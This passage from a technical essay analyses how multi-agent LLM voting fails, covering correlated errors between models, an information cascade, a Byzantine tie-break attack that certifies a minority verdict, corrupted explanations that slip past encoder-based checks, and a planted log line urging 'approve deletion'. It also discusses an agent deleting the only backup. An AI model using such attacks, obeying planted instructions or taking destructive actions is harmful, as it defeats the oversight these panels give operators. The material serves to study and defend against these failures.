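C(7, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3⁷⁻ᵏ,

where C(7, k) is the number of ways to choose k agents from seven. For four, five, six and seven right answers, this gives 22.7%, 31.8%, 24.7% and 8.2%, so the majority is right 87.4% of the time. With 21 agents the figure is 97.4%. The Condorcet jury theorem, from 1785, states that it approaches 100% as the group grows, provided that each member is right more than half the time and errors are independent.

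Now suppose that on half of all questions the seven agents are either all correct (70% of the time) or all wrong (30%). Each agent is still correct 70% of the time, but the majority is correct only ½ × 70% + ½ × 87.4% = 78.7% of the time. Adding agents can't raise this above 85%.

| | Independent errors | Shared draw half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 87.4% | 78.7% |
| Five or more back the wrong answer | 2.9% | 16.4% |
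| A unanimous answer is right | 99.7% | 72.3% |

The second row matters for PBFT, where five of seven votes make a decision final. Oddly, the third row implies that a five-to-two majority, which is right 93% of the time in this model, is better evidence than a unanimous vote, because any dissent proves that the agents didn't share a draw.

Shared errors also make f a less reliable limit on the number of faults. Suppose each of the seven agents is wrong 5% of the time and the designer sets f to two, counting wrong answers as faults. If errors are independent, more than two agents are wrong at once on 0.4% of questions. That rises to 2.7% if the agents are all right or all wrong together on half the questions and err independently on the rest.

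Correlated mistakes don't always make a large group unreliable. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, as a group grows, its chance of a wrong majority approaches the share of situations in which each member is more likely to be wrong than right. If half the questions are hard, agents that are right 85% of the time on easy questions and 55% on hard ones average 70%, and a large enough group of them gets nearly everything right. Agents that are right 95% of the time on easy questions and 45% on hard ones also average 70%, but a large group of them gets nearly all the hard questions wrong. A majority of seven such agents is right 69.6% of the time, slightly less often than one agent alone.

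### How often different models make the same mistake

Researchers often express shared errors as a number of effective votes. If n agents' errors have an average correlation of ρ, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means they always err together, the group is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. In the example above, ρ is 0.5 and the seven agents are worth 1.75 votes. This measures how much the vote share varies by chance. It doesn't give the group's accuracy.

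Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven makers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. The models' average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. They all gave the same answer to 319 of the 1,000 questions and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. Ambiguous questions explain only part of this, because the nine models were still worth just 2.7 votes on the 179 questions where at least 80% of people agreed. Ten human answers were worth an estimated 4.0 to 5.8 votes across three sets of questions.

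Kohli's panel included older models such as GPT-4o, but newer ones also share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three models were worth only 1.4 independent votes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern on a leaderboard of 71 models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed on errors more often.

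Better models therefore make fewer mistakes, but more of those mistakes overlap. Faulty answer keys may explain some of the overlap, because a wrong key marks every accurate model wrong at once, but they probably aren't the main cause. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked the key for a set of estimation questions, and removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the models' average error on each question by only about 5%.

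Correlations are higher still in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. The table shows what seven agents would be worth at each of these correlations:

| Source | Task | Correlation between different models | Effective votes from seven agents |
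|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Comparing sentences | 0.39 | 2.1 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Choosing the better response | 0.56 | 1.6 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | Estimating quantities | 0.59 | 1.5 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Forecasting | 0.77 | 1.2 |

These figures depend on the questions and on how researchers grade the answers. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), the correlation between models from six labs was 0.43 with one grading method and 0.21 with another.

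Enough agents can make the same error to form a quorum for a wrong answer. *ClinEdge* (2026) gave seven AI systems unusual medical cases. On seven of the 11 multiple-choice cases, at least five systems chose the same wrong option. The benchmark collects cases on which models fail, so this rate of shared error is far above normal, but a hospital would most want a second opinion on such cases.

### Whether mixing models helps

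Using several models usually beats asking one model many times, but it may not beat using the best model alone. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 each solve a problem once, independently, and took the most common answer. On 30 competition mathematics problems, this group got 21 right, while a vote among 32 attempts by Qwen3-235B got 13. Part of the gain could come from adding stronger models, so Liu also compared groups whose members were equally accurate. Mixing models still added 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points. Errors correlated at 0.68 between attempts by one model, 0.52 between models from one family and 0.47 between models from different families.

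Other results are less favourable to mixing different models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* tested 4,928 mixtures of models on its main set of estimation questions, and none did significantly better than the best team of identical models.

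Two differences probably explain much of this. The first is how much the models differ in strength. Liu's vote doesn't beat the strongest member when the others are much weaker, although a designer often doesn't know beforehand which member is strongest.

The other factor is how many ways there are to be wrong. Wrong answers to a mathematics problem tend to differ from one another, so they rarely outvote the right one. When Liu's four models agreed unanimously, they were right 99.5% of the time on one mathematics test, but only 77% on a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science and 70% on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A yes-or-no question, such as whether to delete a backup, is the worst case because all the agents that are wrong give the same answer.

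Choosing models from different makers is a poor way to get independent errors. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the average error correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different makers and 0.40 between three Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open-weight one. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8 and the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone reached 93.3% with 1.4 effective votes. On a second test, on safety, the mixed group did best, scoring 71.3%, compared with 68.0% for those three.

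*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) proposes comparing what the models write. Tieman and Markou had 38 models answer 100 open-ended prompts, then measured how much space a compression program saved by compressing two models' responses together instead of separately. Large savings mean the texts have similar patterns. On separate tests, agreement on wrong answers beyond what chance would produce was about half as high in the least similar fifth of pairs as in the most similar fifth. The relationship was weak for individual pairs, so the method is better for shortlisting models than for predicting how a particular team will do.

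Giving copies of one model different instructions does even less. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tried assigning different strategies for competition mathematics, such as working backwards or starting with small cases, and concluded that this doesn't work. In Kohli's experiment, asking all nine models to reason step by step increased their average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

### Weighing votes by confidence

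An agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, about 70% should be correct.

If agents are well calibrated and their errors are independent, there is a best way to weigh their votes on a yes-or-no question. Suppose both answers are equally likely at the start. A vote for "keep" from an agent that is right with probability p multiplies the odds in favour of "keep" by p/(1 − p), and a vote for "delete" divides them by the same kind of factor. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote should have the weight

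ln(p / (1 − p)).

An agent that is right 50% of the time gets no weight, one that is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, and one that is right 99.9% of the time gets 6.91. Six agents at 70% have a combined weight of 5.08, so the one at 99.9% outweighs all six. It should, if its accuracy really is 99.9%. In that case, if the six vote "delete" and it votes "keep", the odds are about six to one that the group should keep the backup.

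But suppose agent 7 claims 99.9% on every question and is right only 70% of the time, like the others. The group now always follows agent 7, so the other six might as well not vote. A designer can limit the damage by capping weights, for example by treating any claim above 90% as 90%. Agent 7 then wins if the others split evenly or four to two, but loses if at least five of them oppose it. The group's accuracy under each rule is:

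| Rule | Agent 7 is really right 70% of the time | Agent 7 is really right 99.9% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 87.4% | 92.9% |
| Weights based on claimed confidence | 70.0% | 99.9% |
| Claims capped at 90% | 81.8% | 98.8% |

The cap keeps most of the benefit of a real expert. Testing an agent's claimed accuracy is better where possible, but it takes many questions. For example, showing with 95% confidence that an agent is right at least 99.9% of the time takes about 3,000 correct answers in a row.

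The formula also fails when errors are correlated, even if every agent is well calibrated. Two copies that always give the same answer should together get the weight of one agent, but the formula counts their evidence twice. Weighting the votes of Kohli's panel by each model's measured accuracy raised the accuracy of the vote only from 72.0% to 72.2%, because the models were about equally good and tended to fail on the same questions.

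### How well models know what they don't know

*AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures whether models admit ignorance by asking factual questions and letting them decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't fully correct, including partial answers and refusals. A model with a rate of 100% gives a wrong answer whenever it doesn't answer correctly.

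The rate varies widely among leading models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon 11%, both at high effort. Artificial Analysis also reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 in late October 2026 and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November, both at maximum effort. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported an improvement from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra.

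These differences affect how much weight to give a model's answer. Suppose two models each get 60% of questions right, but one has a hallucination rate of 4% and the other 59%. The first gives wrong answers to 1.6% of all questions and the second to 23.6%. When the first model answers, it is right 97% of the time, while the second is right 72% of the time. If the questions were yes-or-no, their answers should get weights of 3.6 and 0.9.

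A model with a low hallucination rate isn't necessarily the most knowledgeable. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the test, 68%, but both Gemini models had lower hallucination rates. A model could get a hallucination rate of 0% by refusing every question. The test also doesn't collect probabilities, so it can't show whether a model that reports 90% confidence is right 90% of the time. For a group of agents, the test's main lesson is that "I don't know" should be a possible vote, with a weight of zero.

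### Discussion, conformity and private first votes

Discussion can make agents more confident without giving them new evidence. An agent that is 70% sure and hears six equally confident agents agree with it should become 99.7% sure if their errors are independent. If all seven share a single draw half the time and err independently otherwise, it should become only 72.3% sure. An agent that wrongly assumes independence will therefore be overconfident. If the agents then exchange these higher figures and update again, they count the same evidence twice.

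This is a practical danger, since Batra and colleagues found that agents had fewer independent votes after debating than after reconsidering alone. Both *Not All Flips Are Conformity* and a study by Ko and colleagues found that agents also tend to go wrong when most of their peers do.

Even agents that reason well can lose information by voting in public. Suppose seven agents with independent 70% accuracy vote in turn, and each sees all the earlier votes. If the first two vote "delete", the third should also vote "delete" even if its own reading of the logs favours "keep", because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Since the third agent would vote "delete" whatever its own reading, its vote adds no evidence, and the fourth and all later agents should also follow the first two. Economists call this an information cascade.

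With public voting, the majority is right 83.4% of the time if agents with evenly balanced evidence follow their own reading, compared with 87.4% for private votes. Lopsided mistakes change more, with five or more agents backing the wrong answer 14.4% of the time instead of 2.9%. Public voting makes the votes depend on each other even though the agents' readings of the logs were independent.

Private first votes prevent this. Each agent reads the logs and records its vote before seeing any other, using sealed commitments if some agents might wait and copy. The group can then discuss the evidence and vote again, so it still benefits from shared facts. Software should save both sets of votes so that nobody mistakes a unanimous second vote for seven independent judgements. It should also show each agent its own first answer during the discussion, because hiding it made one small model in *Silent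 Dissent* give in far more often.

Private votes can't remove errors that agents share before they start talking. Kohli's nine models answered separately and were still worth only 2.2 votes.

### The Six Sigma Agent

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) argues that a group can treat wrong answers as crash faults because models' errors are diverse and aren't deliberate attempts to defeat the vote. On this view, the group needs only 2f + 1 members to tolerate f wrong answers.

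The system breaks a job into small tasks, such as extracting a figure from an invoice, and gives each task to five agents running on cheap models. Software groups answers with similar meanings. If the largest group has at least 60% of the answers, a language model picks the answer in that group that it judges most correct and complete. Otherwise the system adds four agents at a time, up to a total of 13.

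The paper claims an error rate of 3.4 per million tasks, the target in the Six Sigma method of manufacturing, compared with 50,000 per million for a single GPT-4o-mini agent. These figures come from a formula, and the paper gives no counts of observed errors to support them. If each agent is wrong 5% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that at least three of five are wrong is 0.116%, or 1,160 per million. For 13 agents, the same formula gives about 1.0 per million, so neither result matches the claimed 3.4.

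The system also doesn't always use 13 agents. Under its stated rule, three matching wrong answers out of five settle a task immediately, although the paper's examples seem to use a stricter rule. The reported votes don't fit well with the assumption that agents make errors independently. About 11% of tasks needed extra agents, but if each agent had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, two or more of the first five would be wrong on only 2.3% of tasks. Some tasks may have been much harder than others, or the software may have treated equivalent answers as different.

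Correlation does far more damage to the claim. Patel and colleagues report a correlation of 0.08 between different model families, much lower than most of the measurements above. Their own model of correlated errors is the shared draw, which gives an error rate of

(1 − ρ) × P + ρ × p,

where P is the error rate of an independent vote and p is that of one agent. With ρ = 0.08 and p = 0.05, the second term alone is 0.004, or 4,000 errors per million. That is still about 12 times better than one agent, but more than 1,000 times worse than the claim. With Kohli's correlation of 0.39, the rate would be about 19,500 per million.

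The paper's conclusion that 11 agents could tolerate a correlation of up to 0.99 comes from an algebra mistake. Even if their errors are uncorrelated, 11 agents miss the target, with 5.8 errors per million, and 13 agents meet it only if the correlation is below about 0.00005.

The comparison with crash faults is also misleading. A crashed agent sends nothing, whereas a mistaken one votes for the wrong answer. In a crash-tolerant group of five, three answers are enough to proceed, but two of those three might be wrong. The figure 2f + 1 can still be right for another reason. If a trusted program collects all five votes and at most two are wrong, the other three form a correct majority. If w agents may be wrong and c others may be silent, the group needs at least

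2w + c + 1

members, so that the right answers outnumber the wrong ones.

This is defensible under several conditions. One trusted program must count the votes, so that agents can't tell different members different things. No malicious agent may break the limit on wrong votes, for example by corrupting other agents. The program must also reliably determine whether two answers match. Most importantly, the designer needs evidence that more than w agents will rarely be wrong together. Patel and colleagues assume that errors seldom coincide, but their formula allows all errors to coincide when there are only two possible answers.

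Reading the total from an invoice can meet these conditions, because agents that misread it will often get different totals and software can compare numbers exactly. Deciding from an ambiguous log whether a backup is safe to delete probably can't meet them, because one misleading entry may lead every agent to the same wrong vote.

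## What a group's signatures on a text prove

In classical consensus, members sign identical strings. PBFT gives each request a digest, a short fingerprint that changes completely if any character of the request changes. The survey *SoK* (2025) explains that all honest members that carry out request number 12 hold the same digest for it. Software can therefore count matching signatures without interpreting the request.

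Language-model agents that write their own conclusions rarely produce identical strings. Suppose agent 1 writes "The old backup can go" and agent 2 writes "It is safe to delete the old backup". They agree, but their digests don't match. If all seven agents phrase it differently, no text gets five signatures.

The agents could sign only a label, such as "delete". This makes the votes easy to count but hides the reasons for them. Suppose three agents vote "delete" because another copy exists, and two because nobody needs the data any more. The label gets its five signatures. If the other copy later turns out to be corrupt, three of the five signers' reason for deleting no longer holds, but nobody can tell this from the signatures.

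One 2026 project addresses this problem by trying to certify that the agents' explanations mean the same thing. Another from the same year has agents vote on a single proposed command and lets their reasons differ.

### Certifying a shared meaning

*Hierarchical Certified Semantic Commitment for Byzantine-Resilient LLM-Agent Collaboration* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) presents the first approach. Each agent submits a record with a verdict, a confidence level, a list of evidence and a written explanation. A model called an encoder turns each record into a list of numbers, and the angle between two lists measures how far apart the texts are in meaning.

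Reliable broadcast gives all honest agents the same records, and each agent's software applies the same rules to them:

1. It groups the records by verdict and takes the largest group. If that group has fewer than 2f + 1 members, the round ends without a decision.
2. Within the group, it looks for at least 2f + 1 records that lie within 37° of a central one. If it finds them, it calculates their geometric median, rounds the numbers, and makes a digest of the result and the verdict for the agents to sign.
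3. If the records are too far apart, the agents sign the verdict alone, provided that it leads the next most popular verdict by at least one vote.
4. If there is no such lead, the round ends without a decision.

A round can end with the agents committing to a meaning, committing only to a verdict, or aborting with a stated reason. Both kinds of commitment come with a certificate signed by 2f + 1 agents, at least f + 1 of them honest. The certificate specifies the kind of commitment so that readers won't mistake a shared verdict for a shared explanation.

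Xu and colleagues tested the protocol on 50 claims about climate change. Ten agents running on GPT-4o-mini, an older model, judged whether the evidence supported each claim, refuted it or was insufficient. Two of the ten were Byzantine. When these two voted without seeing the others' answers, the group certified a meaning for 74% of the claims and only a verdict for another 16%.

Signing a meaning works only if all honest agents calculate exactly the same numbers. When Xu and colleagues encoded the same texts a second time, some numbers differed by up to 0.00000036. Even a difference this small can push a number across a rounding boundary and change the digest. They estimate that, with the rounding they used, two honest agents' digests would match well under 1% of the time. Much coarser rounding would raise this to about 97%, but could shift the result by 8°. The problem didn't arise in their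 experiments because they reused stored numbers.

### A tie that certified the minority's verdict

On one claim, five of the eight honest agents answered "insufficient" and three answered "support". Both Byzantine agents answered "support", which tied the vote at five each. The protocol breaks ties in a fixed, published order that puts "support" first, so "support" became the group's verdict. The five "support" records were close enough to pass the meaning test, and five signatures were enough for a certificate.

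A verdict that most honest agents had rejected received the protocol's strongest kind of certificate. Two of the five signers were Byzantine. The dataset's label for the claim was also "insufficient". The honest agents had all followed the rules, and all of them would have accepted the certificate as valid.

In this run the Byzantine agents couldn't see the honest votes, so the tie was partly luck. An attacker that votes last could create a tie deliberately. Against a five-to-three lead, it would need only two agents to tie the vote and three to win it.

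The flaw was that the software required a one-vote lead to certify a verdict alone but no lead to certify a meaning. Xu and colleagues' repair adds four lines of code that check the lead in both cases. The table shows the drawbacks of different minimum leads. A verdict counts as wrong if it differs from the honest agents' most common verdict.

| Minimum lead | Certified, attackers vote blind | Wrong | Certified, attackers see votes | Wrong |
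|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 90% | 2% | 92% | 0% |
| 1 vote | 88% | 0% | 92% | 0% |
| 2 votes | 86% | 0% | 84% | 0% |
| 3 votes | 72% | 0% | 64% | 0% |

Xu and colleagues recommend a minimum lead of one vote. With this rule, the group loses one decision in 50 when attackers vote blind and none when they see the votes. The rule stops the tie-break attack but doesn't guarantee the right result. Suppose four honest agents answer "insufficient", three "support" and one "refute". Two Byzantine votes for "support" give it a five-to-four lead, and the minority wins again. Because f Byzantine agents can add at most f votes to the winner's lead, only a lead of more than f votes rules this out. With two Byzantine agents, the lead must be at least three, and the group then fails to decide on about a third of the claims.

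The certificate's size also contributed to the problem, because five signatures are the right quorum for seven agents and this group had ten. *The Istanbul BFT Consensus Algorithm* (2020) uses a more general quorum, (n + f)/2 rounded down, plus one. For this group that gives seven, which neither side of a five-to-five tie could have reached. With seven agents and five signatures, the flaw can't arise, because the winner always leads by at least three.

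A quorum of five out of ten also makes the protocol depend on reliable broadcast to give all honest agents the same records, because two sets of five may share no honest agent. If the broadcast failed, three honest agents could sign one verdict and three others a different one, and the two Byzantine agents could complete both certificates by signing both verdicts.

### Why a test of meaning can't certify more rounds

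Xu and colleagues also proved that if a test of meaning and a certified majority vote must both guarantee that the honest agents' most common verdict wins, the test never lets a group decide more often than the vote does. The vote guarantees this when the leading verdict is ahead by more than f votes. For the test, they require more than (n + f)/2 matching explanations, which is at least seven out of ten.

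All seven of those agents gave the same verdict, since the software compares explanations only within one verdict group. That leaves at most three votes for anything else, so the verdict leads by at least four and the majority vote would have certified it too. In general, if c explanations match, the lead is at least

2c − n,

which is more than f whenever c is more than (n + f)/2. Agents that agree on an explanation have already agreed on the verdict, but agents can agree on a verdict for different reasons.

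In the experiment, both methods certified the same claims under these stricter rules. They certified 72% of claims when attackers voted blind and 64% when attackers saw the votes. Only 34% and 28% of claims, respectively, passed the stricter test of meaning. So the test can't produce extra decisions, though it might add information to the ones the group makes anyway.

That information doesn't seem to show whether the verdict is right. Under the original rules, with attackers voting blind, the verdict disagreed with the dataset's label in 10 of the 37 rounds where the group certified a meaning and in one of the eight where it certified only a verdict. Eight rounds are too few for a fair comparison, and the labels contain many errors, but there is no sign that shared explanations made a verdict more reliable.

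### Telling honest explanations from false ones

A certificate of meaning would still be useful if it kept corrupted explanations out. Xu and colleagues' first attacks couldn't test this, because the attackers nearly always chose a different verdict from most honest agents, which put them in a different group. So the researchers wrote new attacks that kept the honest verdict and cited real evidence. Some widened or narrowed the conclusion, for example by changing "the customer table restored correctly" to "every table restored correctly". Others replaced the reasoning with an argument that the evidence didn't support.

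In a trial on ten claims, 70% to 100% of each kind of attack got into the set of explanations behind the certificate. All ten rounds ended in a commitment that included a corrupted explanation. This happened partly because the software accepted chains in which each explanation was near the next, while the written rule requires every explanation to be near a central one. Five of the 73 certificates of meaning from the main experiment didn't meet the written rule.

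The main problem is that honest explanations vary too much, and enforcing the rule wouldn't solve it. The typical honest explanation was 30° from the centre of the honest group, and the typical attack was between 33° and 49° away, depending on the kind of attack. A limit of 57°, wide enough to keep 90% of honest explanations, would also let in the typical attack of every kind. A stricter limit doesn't help either, because when too few explanations pass, the protocol falls back on certifying the verdict and no longer checks explanations.

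A much simpler test worked better. It lists the words that more than half of the other agents used, then measures how much an agent's words overlap with that list. The table shows the share of attacks that each test caught when set to reject 5% of honest explanations. The ranges cover both attackers that tried to imitate honest writing and attackers that didn't.

| Test | Conclusion widened or narrowed | Reasoning replaced |
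|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 0–2% | 6–8% |
| Shared words | 38–40% | 68–80% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 10–30% | 40–50% |
| Shared evidence | 0% | 0% |

The figures for GPT-4o come from only ten claims and the others from 50. The encoder probably does badly because it was trained to ignore differences in wording between texts with the same topic and stance, such as the change from "the customer table" to "every table". Comparing words also gives the same result on every machine, which removes the rounding problem.

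But an attacker can pass the word test by rearranging the words honest agents wrote. "The old backup is corrupt and the new backup is intact" contains the same words as "The new backup is corrupt and the old backup is intact". Xu and colleagues didn't test this attack. The test also can't detect a mistake that most agents share, since it treats whatever most of them wrote as normal.

Restricting what agents may write helped more than changing the encoder would have. On eight claims, Xu and colleagues compared explanations of up to 120 words, forms with fixed fields, and answers of at most six words:

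| Format | Typical honest distance | Distance that covers 90% of honest answers | Typical attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 25° | 39° | 38° |
| Fixed fields | 19° | 36° | 39° |
| Short answer | 1° | 25° | 39° |

With short answers, the typical attack finally fell well outside the range of most honest answers. Although these attacks were cruder than the earlier ones, both the encoder and the word test still missed half of them at a 5% false-alarm rate. A six-word answer also contains little reasoning to certify, and most honest answers were nearly identical at that length, so the software could have compared the strings directly, as classical consensus does.

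### Voting on a command before it runs

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) avoids the problem of matching explanations. One agent proposes a command, and a panel of other agents votes on whether it is safe to run. Every vote refers to the same digest of the command, while each voter gives its own reasons.

Their main example is close to the backup problem. An agent has to keep a database's disks less than 80% full and finds a backup volume at 95%. The volume has a folder called "active", which the agent takes to mean backups still in progress, but the folder holds the only copies the company could restore its data from. The agent decides to empty the folder. The command is correctly written and the agent has permission to run it, so ordinary access controls would allow it and PBFT would carry it out on every machine.

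Under Semantic Quorum Assurance, the agent can't run the command itself. It submits a contract that names the files, the operation and the conditions that must still hold afterwards, such as that a restorable copy exists. It attaches a signed log of what it read and which tools it used. Software then gives the contract a risk score R between 0 and 1:

R = 1 − (1 − R₀)(1 − ηU), where R₀ = max(B × P, γI, λD).

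B is the share of systems affected, P the level of privilege needed, I how irreversible the action is, D how sensitive the data is and U how incomplete the evidence is. The company sets γ, λ and η. Suppose γ is 0.8 and the other terms in R₀ are small. Deleting files is irreversible (I = 1), so R₀ is 0.8 even if the command affects only one folder. If U and η are both 0.5, the incomplete evidence raises the score to 1 − 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.85. Because R₀ uses the maximum instead of an average, a low score on one kind of risk can't offset a high score on another.

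The score determines the size of the panel, which was two, four or seven agents in the experiments. The software picks agents with different models and roles, such as database administrator or backup reviewer, and avoids pairs that have often made the same mistakes. Each agent works in a sealed environment with no network access and a read-only copy of the relevant data. It signs a record containing its vote, reasons, confidence score, identity and role, along with the digests of the contract and evidence and a number identifying the current state of the system. The confidence score depends on the agent's past accuracy, so an agent can't gain influence just by sounding sure.

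The command passes if the approving votes, each multiplied by the voter's weight and confidence, add up to at least a threshold that rises with the risk. Suppose seven agents each have a weight of 1 and a confidence of 0.9, and the threshold is 5. Six approvals total 5.4, which is normally enough. But certain roles have a veto, so the command fails if the one objector is the backup reviewer and its confidence is high enough. The veto lets a lone specialist block the command after finding that the other copy is corrupt, whereas the geometric median in DecentLLMs would limit the specialist's influence. However, one faulty agent with a veto can also block necessary work.

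Only a separate program, the gate, can change the system. It checks the signatures, recalculates which agents should have been on the panel and confirms that the system's state number hasn't changed since the vote. It also checks that the proposing agent has permission, since a panel's opinion that a command is safe doesn't authorise anyone to run it.

The state number stops an attacker from reusing an old approval, but it can miss a conflict between two current ones. He and Yu keep separate numbers for separate parts of the system so that unrelated changes can go ahead in parallel. If two copies of a backup are in different accounts, one panel could approve deleting the first because the second exists, while another approves deleting the second because the first exists. Neither deletion would cancel the other approval, so the gate would have to check again just before each deletion that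 the other copy still exists.

### How often the panel approved unsafe commands

He and Yu wrote 500 scenarios from templates and used 370 clearly safe or unsafe ones for the main test, running each five times. They also removed parts of the design to see which mattered:

| Method | Unsafe commands approved | Safe commands rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| Proposing agent checks its own command | 18.5% | 8.7% |
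| Panel using one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Full design | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| Full design without diversity rules | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Full design without vetoes | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| Full design without confidence weights | 2.1% | 5.8% |
| Full design with generic roles | 14.8% | 15.1% |

The 0.3% is about two approvals in 600 trials. The typical check took 1.45 seconds with two agents and 4.12 seconds with seven. It cost between half a cent and 8 cents, which is cheap for a command that could destroy a company's only backup.

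The comparison with a one-model panel probably exaggerates the value of diversity. That panel used only a compact model, while the full design could also use two leading ones, so some of the improvement may come from stronger models. A panel of copies of one leading model would be a fairer comparison.

The roles also fit the test unusually well. The unsafe scenarios included deleting the only backup, and the panel could include an agent whose job was to protect backups. Panels with generic roles let through 14.8% of unsafe commands, so performance may be much worse on dangers that the designers didn't anticipate. The main results also leave out scenarios with too little evidence for a clear answer, where a cautious panel should refuse or ask a person, even though many real decisions about backups are like this.

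Shared errors weaken the panel too. In simulations by He and Yu, the panel approved 0.1% of unsafe commands when the agents' mistakes were uncorrelated, 0.8% at a correlation of 0.5, 2.6% at 0.75 and 8.4% when the agents always failed together. At the correlations of 0.39 to 0.77 that other researchers found between different models, it would approve roughly 0.6% to 3%.

### What an auditor can learn from a certificate

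Suppose the panel approves the deletion, the gate carries it out, and a month later the company finds that its other copy is corrupt. An auditor can use the certificate to establish which agents approved the deletion, the exact command they approved, the evidence they received and the state of the system at the time. Unless someone stole a signing key, no one can alter this record or attach the signatures to a different command.

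The auditor can't establish that the agents reasoned well. The digest of the evidence shows which log they received, even if the log was wrong. If an attacker had planted a line such as "restore test passed, approve deletion", an agent that obeyed it would still produce a valid signature. A signed explanation shows what an agent wrote, which may not be what determined its vote. Similarly, He and Yu prove that no change gets past a working gate without a valid certificate, but they only estimate how often a certified change is unsafe.

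An auditor who wants to judge the reasoning needs the explanations themselves, but a company may have deleted them for privacy reasons. Xu and colleagues tested whether their certificate of meaning could help without them. The auditor had only the rounded list of numbers and had to decide whether a later account of the group's reasoning was faithful. The test used 150 faithful accounts and 200 corrupted ones, all with the right verdict. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the auditor caught 21% of the corrupted accounts. An ordinary digest of the explanations caught none, because even a faithful paraphrase has a different digest. If the company had kept the signed explanations, the auditor could have recalculated the numbers from them, and the certificate of meaning would have added nothing.

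## Proving identity, authority and intent

A valid signature on a vote shows that someone used a particular key. Before counting the vote or giving the signing agent access to the backup, the group may also need to know who the agent is, who authorised it, what program it runs and what it will do next. Each of these needs different evidence.

### Four claims and the evidence for them

| Claim | Evidence | How another agent checks it | What remains unproved |
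|---|---|---|---|
| Who the agent is | A signature | Verifies it with the agent's registered public key | Whether someone stole the key, or one owner holds several keys |
| Who authorised it | A delegated credential | Follows the signatures back to a person and checks the limits | Whether this action is what the person wanted |
| What program it runs | Hardware attestation | Compares a digest signed by the processor with that of the approved program | How the program will respond to a particular input |
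| What it will do | A binding commitment | Compares the agent's later actions with the commitment | Whether the agent will keep it, and why it made it |

To check agent 4's identity, agent 1 sends it a random number to sign, using a new number each time so that an impostor can't replay an old signature. Some agent systems have no such check. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes software that recognises an agent only by its position in the workflow, so it accepts whatever process answers from that position. The weakness appeared in 77 (52%) of the study's recorded runs.

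In hardware attestation, a protected part of the processor computes a digest of a program when it starts and signs the digest with a key that the manufacturer installed. But a language-model agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, its tools and the model itself. *Agentic JWT Protocol* (2025), a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, identifies each agent by a checksum of its system prompt, tools and configuration, so changing the prompt changes the checksum. However, if the agent's own software reports the checksum, altered software can report the old one, so something the agent can't tamper with has to compute it.

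Many agents also send their prompts to a model on another company's servers, which attestation of the agent's own machine doesn't cover. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes a cryptographic proof that a response came from a particular server, such as OpenAI's, and that nobody altered it on the way. The proof doesn't show that the response is right. Even someone who knew the whole program couldn't be sure how an agent would vote, because two copies of the same model can respond differently to the same log.

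### Sybil attacks

Fault-tolerance formulas are based on the number of members, but anyone can create as many keys as they like. In a Sybil attack, one party joins under many identities to gain votes.

Suppose agents 6 and 7 are hostile and anyone may register. They register four more identities, so six of the 11 members are now hostile. A group of 11 can tolerate at most three Byzantine members, and its quorum is eight. The hostile six can combine with two honest agents to approve "delete" and with two other honest agents to approve "keep". They can also block every decision by staying silent, because the five honest agents are too few to form a quorum.

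With even one false identity, only five of the eight members would have been honest, too few to form the required quorum of six.

Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), proved that a system without a central authority can't exclude Sybil attacks, in which one attacker poses as several members, except under unrealistic assumptions. In such a system, members can test newcomers only by giving them work that uses up a resource, such as computing power for a hard calculation with a deadline. An attacker whose computer is four times as powerful as the weakest honest member's can pass as four members, so the test works only if everyone has about the same resources. Everyone must also take the test at the same moment, or one computer can take it repeatedly under different names.

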